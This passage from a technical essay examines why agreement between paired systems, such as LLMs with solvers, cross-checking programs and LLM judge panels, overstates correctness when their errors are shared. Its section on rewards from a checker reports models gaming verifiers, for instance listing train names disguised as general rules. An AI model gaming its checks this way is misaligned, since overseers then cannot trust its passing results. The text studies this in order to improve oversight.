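This version puts no restriction on patients with poor kidney function. If the hospital uses a solver to check whether such a patient may receive the full 600 mg, the solver will correctly report that the dose breaks no rule. If the hospital also asks the same model directly, the model is likely to misread the sentence the same way and approve the dose too. Both answers would then depend on the same misreading, even though the solver's reasoning is valid.

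*FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) lists other common errors of this kind: models confuse "all" with "some", drop a "not", leave out a premise or add a condition that is not in the text. Clark and Katz say that combining a model with a solver moves mistaken reasoning into the translation rather than eliminating it. The model and solver can even share all their errors. On general-knowledge questions, o3-mini's direct answers always matched its solver's, even when they were wrong.

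A translation is hard to check because there is usually no correct formula to compare it with. Researchers have tried several substitutes, each of which removes a different part of what the two answers share.

### Translating more than once

The simplest check is to have the model translate the sentence again and compare the two formulas. A solver can compare them exactly by searching for a situation in which one is true and the other false. If no such situation exists, the formulas are *logically equivalent*. For the two versions of the kidney rule, the solver would find a patient with poor kidneys who receives the full dose.

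This is stricter than the check in Li and colleagues' system, which compares the answers that two translations lead to. The two versions of the kidney rule give the same answer for a patient with healthy kidneys who receives the full dose, so comparing answers for that patient would not reveal that one version is wrong.

Repeating the translation catches random slips, such as a "not" that the model drops on one attempt and keeps on the next, but it misses errors that the model repeats every time. Suppose a model mistranslates 4% of sentences in the same way on every attempt. On the rest, it makes a random slip 6% of the time, and no two slips produce the same formula.

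| Translations that must all match | Sentences accepted | Right when accepted | Right first translations rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One (no check) | 100% | 90.2% | 0% |
| Two | 88.8% | 95.5% | 6% |
| Three | 83.7% | 95.2% | 12% |
| Five | 74.5% | 94.6% | 22% |

A second translation removes about half the errors among accepted sentences. Further translations make the accepted set slightly worse, because they discard more correct translations while the consistent misreadings always pass. Many wrong answers to Li and colleagues' contract questions passed a similar test, which shows that consistent misreadings are common in practice. Using a different model for the second translation helps only if the two models misread different sentences (see "Agreement between two learned models").

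### Translating back into English

In another check, described in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026), a model translates a rule into logic, the formula back into English, and that English into logic again. A solver then determines whether the first and last formulas are equivalent. If they are not, a model looks for the first step that went wrong and tries to repair it, up to three times. Amrollahi and colleagues tested this on 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas law, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2.

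This check can miss errors because the solver never compares either formula with the original rule. Suppose the model has written the kidney rule the wrong way round. It translates the formula back as "If the kidneys are healthy, give the full dose", which accurately describes the wrong formula. Translating that sentence into logic gives the same wrong formula, so the check passes. Amrollahi and colleagues recognise that the two formulas can agree and still be wrong.

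Only the first translation uses the original rule, so if the model does the other two steps perfectly, the formulas will match no matter what mistake it made in the first. Better models could therefore make this check less useful. A mismatch doesn't prove that the first formula is wrong either, because the error may have occurred in a later step.

Amrollahi and colleagues found that rules that failed the check had drifted in meaning 1.4 to 2.5 times as much as rules that passed. To measure drift, they had a separate, much smaller language model compare each original rule with its back-translation. This suggests that the check is somewhat informative, but the method itself produces part of the difference. A poor back-translation changes the English and also tends to make the formulas differ, even when the first formula was right.

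Comparing the two English texts is a better test of the first translation because it checks against the original rule. Amrollahi and colleagues used this comparison only to analyse their results, but a hospital could use it as the check. A pharmacist who cannot read logic could see at once that "only if" had become "if". However, this depends on an accurate back-translation. A model biased towards the sensible rule might describe the wrong formula as if it were the right one.

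All the translations also share a fixed vocabulary. Amrollahi and colleagues gave the model a list of the concepts it could use for each area of law, which they drafted by hand and expanded with a language model. If that list could not express an exception in the law, both formulas would probably leave it out.

Clark and Katz measured how often such checks fail, using three small language models that are much weaker than the current leaders. They changed one thing in each of a set of correct formulas, such as removing a "not" or reversing an "if", then translated both versions into English and back into logic. On the ProofWriter problems, 90.3% of the correct formulas passed, but so did 78% of the wrong ones. If a formula has a 50% chance of being correct before the check, passing raises that to only 54%. When the check instead compared the English back-translation with the original sentence,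 it accepted only 13.7% of the wrong formulas but rejected 47% of the correct ones.

### A grammar as the second translator

Clark and Katz's own system, FOL-Proof, gets its second translation from a source that did not learn from text. The English Resource Grammar is a large set of rules about English sentence structure that linguists wrote by hand. The system works as follows:

1. It checks that the model's formula is well formed.
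2. The grammar analyses the original sentence and returns every structure it allows, up to a limit.
3. For each structure, another program lists the possible readings. "Every student read a book" has two, because the students may have read different books or all read the same one.
4. A fixed set of rules turns each reading into a formula.
5. The solver Z3 compares each of these formulas with the model's.

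FOL-Proof accepts the model's formula if it is equivalent to any of the readings. It rejects the formula only if it has searched completely and none of the readings it can handle matches. Otherwise it *abstains*, giving no verdict.

The table compares it with other checks on deliberately altered formulas. PrOntoQA is another set of reasoning problems, and LongFaithCheck contains 2,000 longer sentences that Clark and Katz wrote to be difficult. Each cell gives the share of correct formulas the check did not accept, then the share of wrong formulas it accepted.

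| Check | ProofWriter | PrOntoQA | LongFaithCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula to English and back to a formula | 9.7%, 78.0% | 5.8%, 84.0% | 99.1%, 1.2% |
| Formula to English, compared with the original | 47.0%, 13.7% | 2.3%, 2.4% | 40.9%, 31.6% |
| One model judges the formula | 19.9%, 2.2% | 5.4%, 1.6% | 1.2%, 50.1% |
| Three models judge it and vote | 0.6%, 38.9% | 2.9%, 35.1% | 0.1%, 73.2% |
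| FOL-Proof | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |

Voting made the model judges worse at detecting errors on all three sets. Two of the three models accept almost anything, so they outvote the best judge when it correctly objects.

FOL-Proof's perfect scores need qualification. The ProofWriter test evidently included only sentences the grammar could handle, because the system abstained on 22% of the roughly 8,000 correct translations in Clark and Katz's fuller set. The problem sets also use simple, regular English. For each set, a language model helped write the rules that turn the grammar's readings into formulas, and Clark and Katz tested those rules partly on cases from the same sets. A hospital protocol full of abbreviations, tables and exceptions would probably cause many more abstentions.

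FOL-Proof also did well on translations that models had produced by themselves. Its verdicts matched the answer key for 99.7% of 3,000 translations of the LongFaithCheck sentences, only 692 of which were right. The exceptions were ten formulas that it accepted but the key marked as wrong. Five came from sentences like "Some nurse checked every dose". In the key, this means that a single nurse checked them all, while the models' formulas allowed a different nurse for each dose. Clark and Katz reasonably accept both readings.

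The other five are more worrying. They came from sentences like "Some dose is not safe", which the models had translated as "No dose is safe". The grammar allows this reading, although Clark and Katz acknowledge that people would not normally understand the sentence that way. FOL-Proof catches a misreading that the grammar rules out, but it accepts one that the grammar allows, even if the writer meant something else. Clark and Katz cite a study in which up to 48% of the sentences in collections of formalized text had more than one legitimate reading. Choosing between these readings often takes knowledge of the subject, which a grammar does not include.

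FOL-Proof's caution also leaves many questions unanswered. In another test, Clark and Katz let a reasoning program answer a ProofWriter question only if FOL-Proof had accepted the translation of every sentence in it. The program answered only 25.5% of the 20,058 questions, all of them correctly. When it used the first translation that ran, without checking it, it answered 76.5% of the questions correctly and about 13% incorrectly. One sentence without a verdict blocks the whole problem, so longer documents are more likely to be blocked. If FOL-Proof had a 95% chance of accepting each sentence independently, it would accept every sentence in a 20-sentence protocol only 36% of the time.

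Designers can also undo the benefit by letting the model see the second translation. Clark and Katz gave models up to three attempts to repair each of 500 rejected formulas. Asking only for another attempt produced an acceptable formula in 4.8% of cases. Describing the error raised this to 22.8%, and showing the model the grammar's own formulas raised it to 62.6%. Showing the formulas may be a good way to obtain usable ones, but if the model copies the grammar's formula, their agreement is not independent evidence that the formula is correct.

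### Listing what the subsystems share

A designer can look for common causes before building anything by listing what the two subsystems share. The list should include the data they both read, such as measurements and records, and the assumptions built into both, such as units, definitions and the correctness of the protocol. It should also include anything both inherit from whoever or whatever made them, such as a programmer's interpretation, a code library or a model's reading of a sentence. Each item should be traced to its original source, because two separate data feeds may both begin with the same nurse and the same scales.

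For each item, the designer then asks what would happen to the comparison if that item were wrong. This is often easy to test. An engineer can change the weight in a copy of a patient's record from 60 to 132 and run both subsystems. If both doses rise to about 660 mg, comparing them cannot catch a wrong weight. For the hospital, part of the list might look like this:

| Shared item | If it is wrong | A check that does not depend on it |
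|---|---|---|
| Weight in the record (read) | Both calculate for the wrong weight | A second weighing, or the weight from an earlier visit |
| Kidney results (read) | Both miss a recent decline | The date of the sample, or a new test |
| Patient's identity (read) | Both calculate a good dose for someone else | A scan of the patient's wristband |
| Protocol (assume) | Both follow the same bad rule | A guideline from another body |
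| Meaning of "body weight" (assume) | Both use the wrong weight for obese patients | A question to the protocol's authors |
| One model's reading of the protocol (inherit) | The formula and the direct answer match but are wrong | A translation by a person or a grammar |

The checks in the last column don't have to calculate a dose. A program that only compares today's weight with last month's can catch the 132 kg entry, but a second dose calculator as sophisticated as the first could not.

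If the hospital can't find a separate check for an item, it should estimate how often the item is wrong and limit its confidence accordingly, as with the out-of-date kidney results. These error rates add up if the errors seldom occur together. For example, if 1% of records hold old kidney results, 0.5% hold a wrong weight and 0.1% belong to another patient, agreement cannot justify more than about 98.4% confidence.

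No list of common causes will be complete. The A320's maintenance instructions warned workers to protect the sensors from water, but an engineer listing the common causes of a wrong angle could easily have left out how workers washed the aircraft. This is a reason to include at least one comparison that starts from entirely different data, as the two weight estimates did at Perpignan. That comparison detected the fault but produced only a message that nobody read, which is a reason to decide in advance what a disagreement will trigger.

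## When one subsystem is trained or tested against the other

Engineers who list common causes of failure before building two subsystems will miss any that arise afterwards. Developers often adjust one subsystem until it agrees with another, for example by training it to satisfy a rule, rewarding it for passing a check, or fixing whatever makes two programs disagree. These adjustments can improve the subsystems, but they also make agreement weaker evidence that the subsystems are correct.

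Agreement is evidence that an answer is right only to the extent that a wrong answer would be unlikely to produce it. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and a checker accepts every right answer and 1% of the wrong ones. Acceptance multiplies the odds of 9 to 1 by 100, so an accepted answer is right 99.9% of the time. If developers then train the model to get answers past this checker, the remaining errors may be mostly ones the checker misses, as with the retrained car controller. If the model is still right 90% of the time but the checker now accepts half of the wrong answers, acceptance only doubles the odds, and an accepted answer is right 94.7% of the time.

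### Networks that satisfy the rule

Some systems combine a neural network with a fixed rule and are trained as a whole. The network takes an image and outputs *concepts*, such as a pedestrian or a red light, and the rule turns these into a decision. People usually label only the correct decision for each training image, because labelling every concept costs much more. Such a system can make accurate decisions that comply with the rule but give its concepts the wrong meaning, which *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) calls a *reasoning shortcut*.

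The main example is the car that can confuse pedestrians with red lights and still behave correctly, because it must stop for both. Suppose its network swaps the two, and an engineer reuses it in an ambulance whose emergency rule is to go unless there is a pedestrian.

| In the road | Network reports | Ordinary car | Ambulance should | Ambulance does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Goes | Go | Goes |
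| Red light only | Pedestrian only | Stops | Go | Stops |
| Pedestrian only | Red light only | Stops | Stop | Goes |
| Both | Both | Stops | Stop | Stops |

The ambulance drives at the pedestrian in the third row. The ordinary car is right in every row, so no number of extra training images would expose the mistake.

This confusion is one of many that the rule allows. The network always decides correctly if it reports "neither" when the road is clear and any of the other three combinations in each of the other three scenes. Only one of the 27 ways to do this also gets every concept right.

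Marconato and colleagues trace shortcuts to four conditions: the rule gives the same decision for different concepts, the training data leaves out some combinations, the training score doesn't measure the concepts, and the network is flexible enough to learn the wrong meaning. Changing the training data is sometimes enough to fix the problem. Suppose a network learns to read handwritten digits only from the sums 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It can read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and still get both sums right. Adding the examples 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 leaves only the correct reading.

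Training on a second task can help too, but the benefit is easy to overestimate. If the network must also give the products, 20 and 6, it can still swap 4 with 5 and get both the sum and the product right, although Marconato and colleagues state that only the correct reading remains. Also asking which digit is larger would rule out this swap. With less supervision, the shortcuts can be trivial. Marra and colleagues describe a network that sees three digits and learns only that the first two must add up to the third. It can satisfy this rule by reading every digit as 0.

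The most direct remedy is to label the concepts in some of the images. A version that needs less labelling gives the network a few labelled examples of each concept and trains it to match new images to them. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) used one labelled image per concept on two artificial tasks. In Marconato and colleagues' survey of the results, both remedies prevented all shortcuts in arithmetic and in puzzles about simple shapes. None of the four remedies tried on real dashcam images, including these two, prevented all shortcuts there.

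If developers can't remove the shortcuts, they can at least find out which concepts are doubtful. A method called bears trains several networks, usually five to ten, to make the right decisions while interpreting the concepts as differently as possible. In the driving example, the networks would disagree about pedestrians and red lights but agree about green lights, which the rule does not let them confuse. Their agreement about green lights is some evidence that they interpret the concept correctly, because they were trained to disagree. It is not conclusive, since a small group of networks may miss another interpretation that also leads to the right decisions.

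### Rewards from a checker

Developers also train language models against symbolic checkers. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a model attempts a task, a program checks the result, and training makes answers like those that passed more likely. If the checker accepts some wrong answers, training can reward those too, so the model can raise its reward without doing the intended task, which is called *reward hacking*.

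Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave models descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and asked for a general rule that explained the direction, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The checker applied each rule to the trains and checked whether it gave the right directions. A model could therefore pass by listing the eastbound trains by name instead of finding a general rule. Some models did this openly, while others disguised the list as a rule about particular cars.

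Helff and colleagues renamed the trains and cars and checked each answer again to detect these shortcuts. A real rule, such as one about red cars, still works after the renaming, but a list of names fails. The table shows the results on the 250 hardest tasks. Its counts of real rules are calculated from rounded percentages.

| Model | Real rules | Accepted shortcuts | Shortcuts among accepted answers |
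|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 125 | 1 | 1% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 110 | 59 | 35% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 58 | 18 | 24% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5 nano | 8 | 184 | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 3 | 0 | 0% |

These models are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. But the rates vary enough between models that the same checker's approval can be nearly conclusive for one and nearly worthless for another.

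Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to training with verifiable rewards, because the eight models without it took none. This comparison is suggestive at best, since they had to assume how OpenAI trained its models, and two of the three open Olmo models with such training also took no shortcuts. Their controlled experiment is better evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, one with the original checker and one with the renaming check. For the first copy, the two checks gave similar scores until about step 250. The original checker's score then kept rising while the renaming check's score levelled off, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. The second copy showed almost no gap.

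Reward hacking can also make a model worse at the real task. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) used programs that allow or block an action according to ten features, such as the tool and the user's role. A model had to cite the features that determined each decision. There are only 124,416 possible combinations of feature values, so the researchers could calculate exactly which features mattered. They then trained the model with a flawed checker that tested only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision, so an answer could never fail for citing extra features.

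After 150 training steps, the flawed checker scored the model at 0.940, but the model's true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. In one late answer, the model cited eight features when three settled the decision. Training with the exact checker raised the true score to 0.871 on average. The flawed checker did some damage in all ten repeat runs, but the amount varied and clearly exceeded noise in only seven.

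### Why some loopholes grow

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) found much less harm. Zhang trained small coding models on 250 programming tasks, rewarding them for passing either about three tests per task or about 105. In the main experiment, 2,821 programs were rewarded for passing the short test sets but failed the longer ones, and about 48% of these programs were actually wrong. Yet false passes did not become more common over 400 training steps, and on new tasks the two versions of the model differed by only 0.2 percentage points. The untrained models had already written the same wrong programs, so training seems to have preserved old errors without teaching new ones.

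*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) offers an explanation for the conflicting results. The researchers trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication questions, with a checker that accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each. In some runs, each question had its own accepted wrong answer, while in others all 64 shared the same one. The checker made the same number of mistakes either way.

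Before training, about 13% of the model's rewarded answers were wrong. Training cut this to 2.5% when the rewarded wrong answer differed from question to question, but the share ended at 16% when it was the same for all of them. The model uses the same parameters for every question, so rewarding a wrong answer on one question makes it more likely on the others. If it earns no reward there, training makes it less likely again, but if it is rewarded there too, training reinforces it. The rise from 13% to 16% was within the margin of error, but with larger training steps the shared wrong answer came to dominate much more clearly.

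This fits the other two experiments. An answer that lists the eastbound trains passes on every train task, so training can reinforce that strategy on all of them. By contrast, in the largest group of false passes that Zhang examined, all 55 wrong programs were different. A checker's error rate is therefore a poor predictor of what happens when a model trains against it. In the multiplication experiment, two repairs that removed the same number of the checker's errors led to accuracies up to 38 percentage points apart.

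### Testing two programs against each other

In *back-to-back testing*, programmers run two programs on the same inputs and investigate every disagreement. This takes little effort because nobody needs to know the right answers in advance, but faults that make both programs give the same wrong answer remain in both.

Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, considered the worst case, in which programs that fail together always give the same wrong answer. Testing then improves each program but not the pair. Suppose two programs each fail on 1% of demands, including 0.1% on which both fail. If programmers correctly fix every fault that a disagreement reveals, each program's failure rate could fall to 0.1%, but both would still fail on the same 0.1% of demands.

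| Stage | Each program fails | Both fail | Error correlation | Agreed answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 1.00% | 0.10% | 0.09 | 99.9% |
| Half of the disagreements fixed | 0.55% | 0.10% | 0.18 | 99.9% |
| All of the disagreements fixed | 0.10% | 0.10% | 1 | 99.9% |

Before the testing, agreement between the programs raises confidence in an answer from 99% to 99.9%. Afterward, each program is right 99.9% of the time by itself, and agreement adds nothing. The testing was worthwhile because each program now fails a tenth as often. But the second program is no longer useful as a check on the first, and an engineer who cites both the improved programs and their perfect agreement is counting the same benefit twice.

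The result is worse if programmers always settle disagreements in favour of the same program. If the hospital assumes that its rules program is right and retrains the model to match it, the model will learn the rules program's errors. With the figures in the table, both would then fail on the same 1% of demands, and an agreed answer would be right 99.0% of the time, down from 99.9% before any testing.

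Even when testers have a trusted source of right answers, using the same tests for both programs makes their failures more dependent. Popov and Littlewood extended the difficulty model to show this. For one demand, let ζ be the chance that a program still fails on it after a randomly chosen set of tests, and let ξ be the same chance for one particular set:

- with separate test sets, the chance that both programs fail is ζ²
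- with a shared test set, it is ζ² + the variance of ξ across test sets

Suppose every programmer makes a certain mistake, and half of all test sets expose it. The mistake survives in both programs 25% of the time if they are tested with separate sets, but 50% of the time if they share one. Knight and Leveson avoided this increase by using separate acceptance tests for each program. If running tests takes little effort, however, running both sets on both programs is at least as good for the pair as testing them separately, and better for each program.

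Popov and Littlewood add that an instruction sent to every team works much like a shared test. If one team asks about an ambiguous requirement and all the teams get the answer, a correct answer removes the same misreading from every program, and a wrong one puts the same fault into all of them.

Shared tests don't necessarily increase the *proportion* of remaining faults that the two programs share, though. *Modeling the Impact of Testing on Diverse Programs* (Bishop, 2015) treats programmers' mistakes as drawn from a common pool. Suppose 10% of each program's faults also occur in the other, and testing against trusted answers removes 90% of all faults. If both programs go through the same tests, and widespread mistakes are as easy to find as unusual ones, about 10% of the remaining faults are still shared. If the tests remove faults at random from each program independently, only about 1%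 are. With shared tests, the proportion rises if they find the unusual mistakes first. In the table above, it rises because disagreement is the only sign of failure.

Even a small proportion of shared faults limits how much a second program can improve reliability. Bishop cites data from a programming contest in which pairing programs reduced failures by a factor of about 100 at most, however reliable the individual programs were. His model predicts that limit if 1% of faults are shared.

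Comparing more programs helps if at least one of them lacks the fault. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* reports 61 distinct faults among twenty programs, with similar faults in as many as 14 of them. If an engineer picked two of the twenty at random, there would be a 48% chance that both were among those 14, and comparing them would miss the fault if their wrong answers matched. Comparing all twenty would expose it on any input that triggers it, because the other six would get the answer right.

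### Inputs found by search

The failure rates given so far are averages over ordinary use, and they don't apply when someone searches for inputs that make both subsystems fail. Suppose two subsystems give the same wrong answer on one ordinary demand in a million. An attacker who can recognise such a failure and try 1,000 random demands a second will find one in about 17 minutes on average, and can then use it repeatedly. The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture likewise needed only one expression that both kernels wrongly accepted.

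Different designs give limited protection against this. Small changes to a picture that make one image classifier mislabel it often make other classifiers mislabel it too, even when their designs differ. An attacker who can test each change on a group of classifiers can search for a picture that fools them all. A low rate of joint failure on ordinary photographs is weak evidence that this search will be hard.

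A system that lets a model retry until a checker accepts its answer is searching for answers that pass, even if no one is attacking the checker. Suppose 90% of questions are easy, and each attempt at an easy question has a 95% chance of producing a right answer and a 0.1% chance of producing a wrong answer that passes. For hard questions, the chances are 1% and 2%, respectively. With one attempt per question, 0.3% of accepted answers are wrong. With unlimited independent retries, 6.8% are wrong, because every hard question now ends with an accepted answer, and two-thirds of those are wrong. More reasoning may have a similar effect. As GPT-5 mini's reasoning effort increased in the train experiment, it found more real rules, but shortcuts also made up a larger share of its accepted answers.

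Developers can search for a checker's mistakes before a model finds them. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) generates test outputs and looks for ones that a checker wrongly accepts, for instance because the checker runs only the tests that the model can see. Zhang took 16 sample programs per task from the untrained model and counted those that passed the short tests but failed the long ones. The count predicted which tasks would reward wrong programs during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

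### Checks kept out of training

Developers can reply that they only need to keep some checks out of training. If training never rewarded a model for passing a check, a pass should count for as much as it would have before training. The renaming check supports this reply, since it exposed shortcuts that the original checker had accepted.

To expose the error, the held-out check needs more than new inputs. It has to examine something that the training check ignored, such as whether the driving network reports a pedestrian when there is one. Arunkumar and colleagues measured the flawed score of 0.940 on decision programs that the model had never trained on. Citing extra features worked there too, so the checker was just as wrong about the new cases. The driving network would also pass a test on new dashcam images if the test checked only whether the car stopped.

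Once developers train on the better check, it is no longer held out. When Helff and colleagues trained on the renaming check, the gap between the two scores stayed near zero. They conclude that this prevents shortcuts, but a shortcut that passed both checks would also have left the gap near zero. The result shows that the model stopped gaining from lists of names, but detecting any other shortcut would require a third check.

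A check can lose its value even if no model trains on it. Suppose developers build 20 versions of a faulty model, each with an independent 5% chance of passing a held-out check by luck, and release any version that passes. The chance that at least one passes is 64%. Releasing the versions that pass selects for agreement with the check almost as surely as training on it would.

People can also audit a random sample of the answers the checker accepted. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) used audits to correct the rewards in simple one-step decision problems, which reduced reward hacking and increased the number of correct answers. But the audited answers then become part of training, so developers need a fresh sample to measure how many errors remain.

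## Agreement between two learned models

Two subsystems can share errors even if nobody trains or tests one against the other, because both may have learned from the same material. This is a particular risk when one language model checks another's output, which is now common practice. A second model is quick to add and needs no hand-written rules. Suppose the hospital replaces its rules program with a language model from a different company. Both models may still repeat a dosing mistake that is common in the text they learned from, as the coding agents probably did with the circumcircle.

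### The same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models that are both wrong choose the same wrong answer. They used the published answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face. On Helm, where each question has three wrong options, the average pair matched 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random guesses. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the average pair matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guesses. Two models with no publicly stated connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, matched on 99.87% of the Helm questions that both got wrong.

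Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, an answer they agreed on would be right 98.0% of the time. Now suppose their error correlation is 0.25, about the average for the text outputs that Gorbett and colleagues tested, and that when both are wrong they pick the same wrong option 60% of the time, as on Helm. An agreed answer is then right 93.4% of the time, so the share of agreed answers that are wrong more than triples, from 2.0% to 6.6%.

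Using more accurate models does not solve this problem. Kim and colleagues used regression to find out which pairs of models most often give the same wrong answer. On the Hugging Face questions, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points to the rate at which wrong answers matched, and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. More accurate models also matched more often, even after controlling for these factors. On Helm, the regression predicts that two models of average accuracy from different companies will give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both get wrong. For two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average, it predicts 74%.

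Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure, called CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

*Observed agreement* is the probability that the two models choose the same option when each samples from the probabilities it assigns to the options, averaged over all questions. *Chance agreement* is the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy that spread their errors evenly. CAPA is 0 for such models and can be at most 1. The pair in the example gives the same answer on 72.8% of questions, and chance agreement is 65.3%, so its CAPA is 0.22. Unlike the error correlation, CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, so it is more useful for judging what a comparison would miss.

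Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. On both sets of questions, CAPA rose with accuracy. Nobody has established why, but one possible reason is that accurate models no longer make the easy mistakes, so their remaining errors are mostly on questions with a tempting wrong option. However, models in the study were only slightly more similar on harder questions. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and preliminary results from the same study suggest that changing the network's architecture may not be enough to reverse it.

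### A judge that shares the mistake

Developers often use one model to grade another's answers. If the judge would have made the same mistake, it will mark a wrong answer as right. Suppose a judge that is right on 80% of questions grades two candidates by comparing their answers with its own. The judge and the weaker candidate are both wrong on 15% of questions, and the judge and the stronger candidate are both wrong on 8%. In 60% of those cases, they give the same wrong answer.

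| | Weaker candidate | Stronger candidate |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 60% | 90% |
| Judge and candidate both right | 55% | 78% |
| Judge and candidate give the same wrong answer | 9% | 5% |
| Score the judge gives | 64% | 83% |

The judge gives the weaker candidate credit for mistakes it shares with the judge, and marks the stronger candidate down when that candidate is right and the judge is wrong. As a result, a gap of 30 percentage points shrinks to 19. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern on Helm, where judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

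Goel and colleagues had nine language models mark free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the same questions, the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%. All nine judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy.

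### The effective number of votes

If one judge may share a candidate's mistakes, a panel of judges looks safer. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how much independent information such a panel contains. The *effective number of votes* is

*n*_eff = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

where *k* is the number of judges and ρ is the average error correlation between pairs of them. The formula comes from survey statistics. The average of *k* equally correlated votes varies as much from question to question as the average of *n*_eff independent ones. If ρ is 0, every judge adds a full vote. If ρ is 1, the whole panel is worth one.

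Kohli had nine models from seven companies decide how pairs of sentences were related, such as whether the second followed from the first or contradicted it. The test used 1,000 pairs, and the right answer for each was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. The judges' average error correlation was 0.391, which gives these values:

| Judges | Effective votes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.44 |
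| 5 | 1.95 |
| 9 | 2.18 |
| 100 | 2.52 |

However many judges the panel had, it could not exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6 effective votes, unless the new judges' errors were less correlated.

All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and 29 of those answers (9.1%) were wrong. If the judges had erred independently, about 0.02% would have been wrong. The panel as a whole was right 72.0% of the time. Kohli's simulation of independent judges with the same error rates predicted 94%, even after allowing for some pairs being harder than others. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

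Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since the "right" answer was only the most popular one. But ambiguity does not explain all of them. The nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, and 1.99 votes on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses and the right choice is fixed in advance.

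### Models from different families

An obvious remedy is to choose models from different *families*, or series of models from different developers. Gorbett and colleagues tested how much this helps, using 15 models from five families and five datasets of true and false claims. They obtained two verdicts from each model, one from its text output and one from a *probe*, a simple classifier applied to the numbers inside the network. The models ranged from 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters and answered without first writing out their reasoning, so current models that reason at length may do better.

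Agreement between text outputs was often weak evidence. After Gorbett and colleagues corrected for the outputs' bias toward "yes", between 8% and 37% of the claims a typical pair of models accepted were false on three of the datasets. On simple factual statements, less than 3% were false. Each true claim in this test came with a false counterpart, so if both models had picked at random, 50% of the claims they agreed on would have been false.

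Probes did better than outputs. Both probes in a pair accepted 9.1% of false claims, compared with 13.3% for outputs. But they did so by being more accurate, and their errors were at least as correlated. The comparison between families, which used two kinds of probe, gave these averages:

| Kind of probe | Error correlation, same family | Error correlation, different families | Both accept a false claim, same family | Both accept a false claim, different families |
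|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | 0.36 | 0.26 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic | 0.42 | 0.35 | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Mixing model families lowered the correlation for both kinds of probe but made little difference to how often two probes accepted the same false claim. Correlation accounts for only part of that joint error rate, and the rest is the product of the two probes' individual error rates (see "How much an agreement proves"). Among the three families with more than one model, mixing reduced the part due to correlation for mass-mean probes from 4.9% to 3.8% of false claims, while the product rose slightly, from 4.9% to 5.1%.

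Individual pairs differed far more than this. The rate at which both models accepted a false claim ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer will learn more from testing the pair than from knowing who made the models. Kohli's results support this. Pairs from the same company had an average error correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different companies, but the three most correlated pairs were all from different companies. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between a Claude model and a Gemini model. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven companies reduced the panel from 2.18 effective votes to 1.93.

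### Shared contradictions

Measuring a pair normally requires the right answers, which the hospital may not have. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared errors without them, by testing models on pairs of opposite claims. For example, the hospital could ask both models separately about these two:

- 61 is smaller than 72.
- 61 is larger than 72.

Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so if both models accept both claims, they have both accepted the false one. The hospital knows this without knowing which claim is false. The share of pairs where both models accept both claims is a lower bound on how often they accept the same false claim. Gorbett and colleagues call this share the *consistency floor*.

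Suppose the hospital tests 100 pairs and both models accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of those ten, both also accept the true claim, so the floor is 6%. In the other four, both models accept "larger" and reject "smaller". These answers are wrong but consistent, so the verdicts alone cannot distinguish them from correct agreement. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no other calculation on the same verdicts can raise the floor unless it assumes something about which claims are true. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" on a pair would turn a correct agreement into a shared error without changing any verdict.

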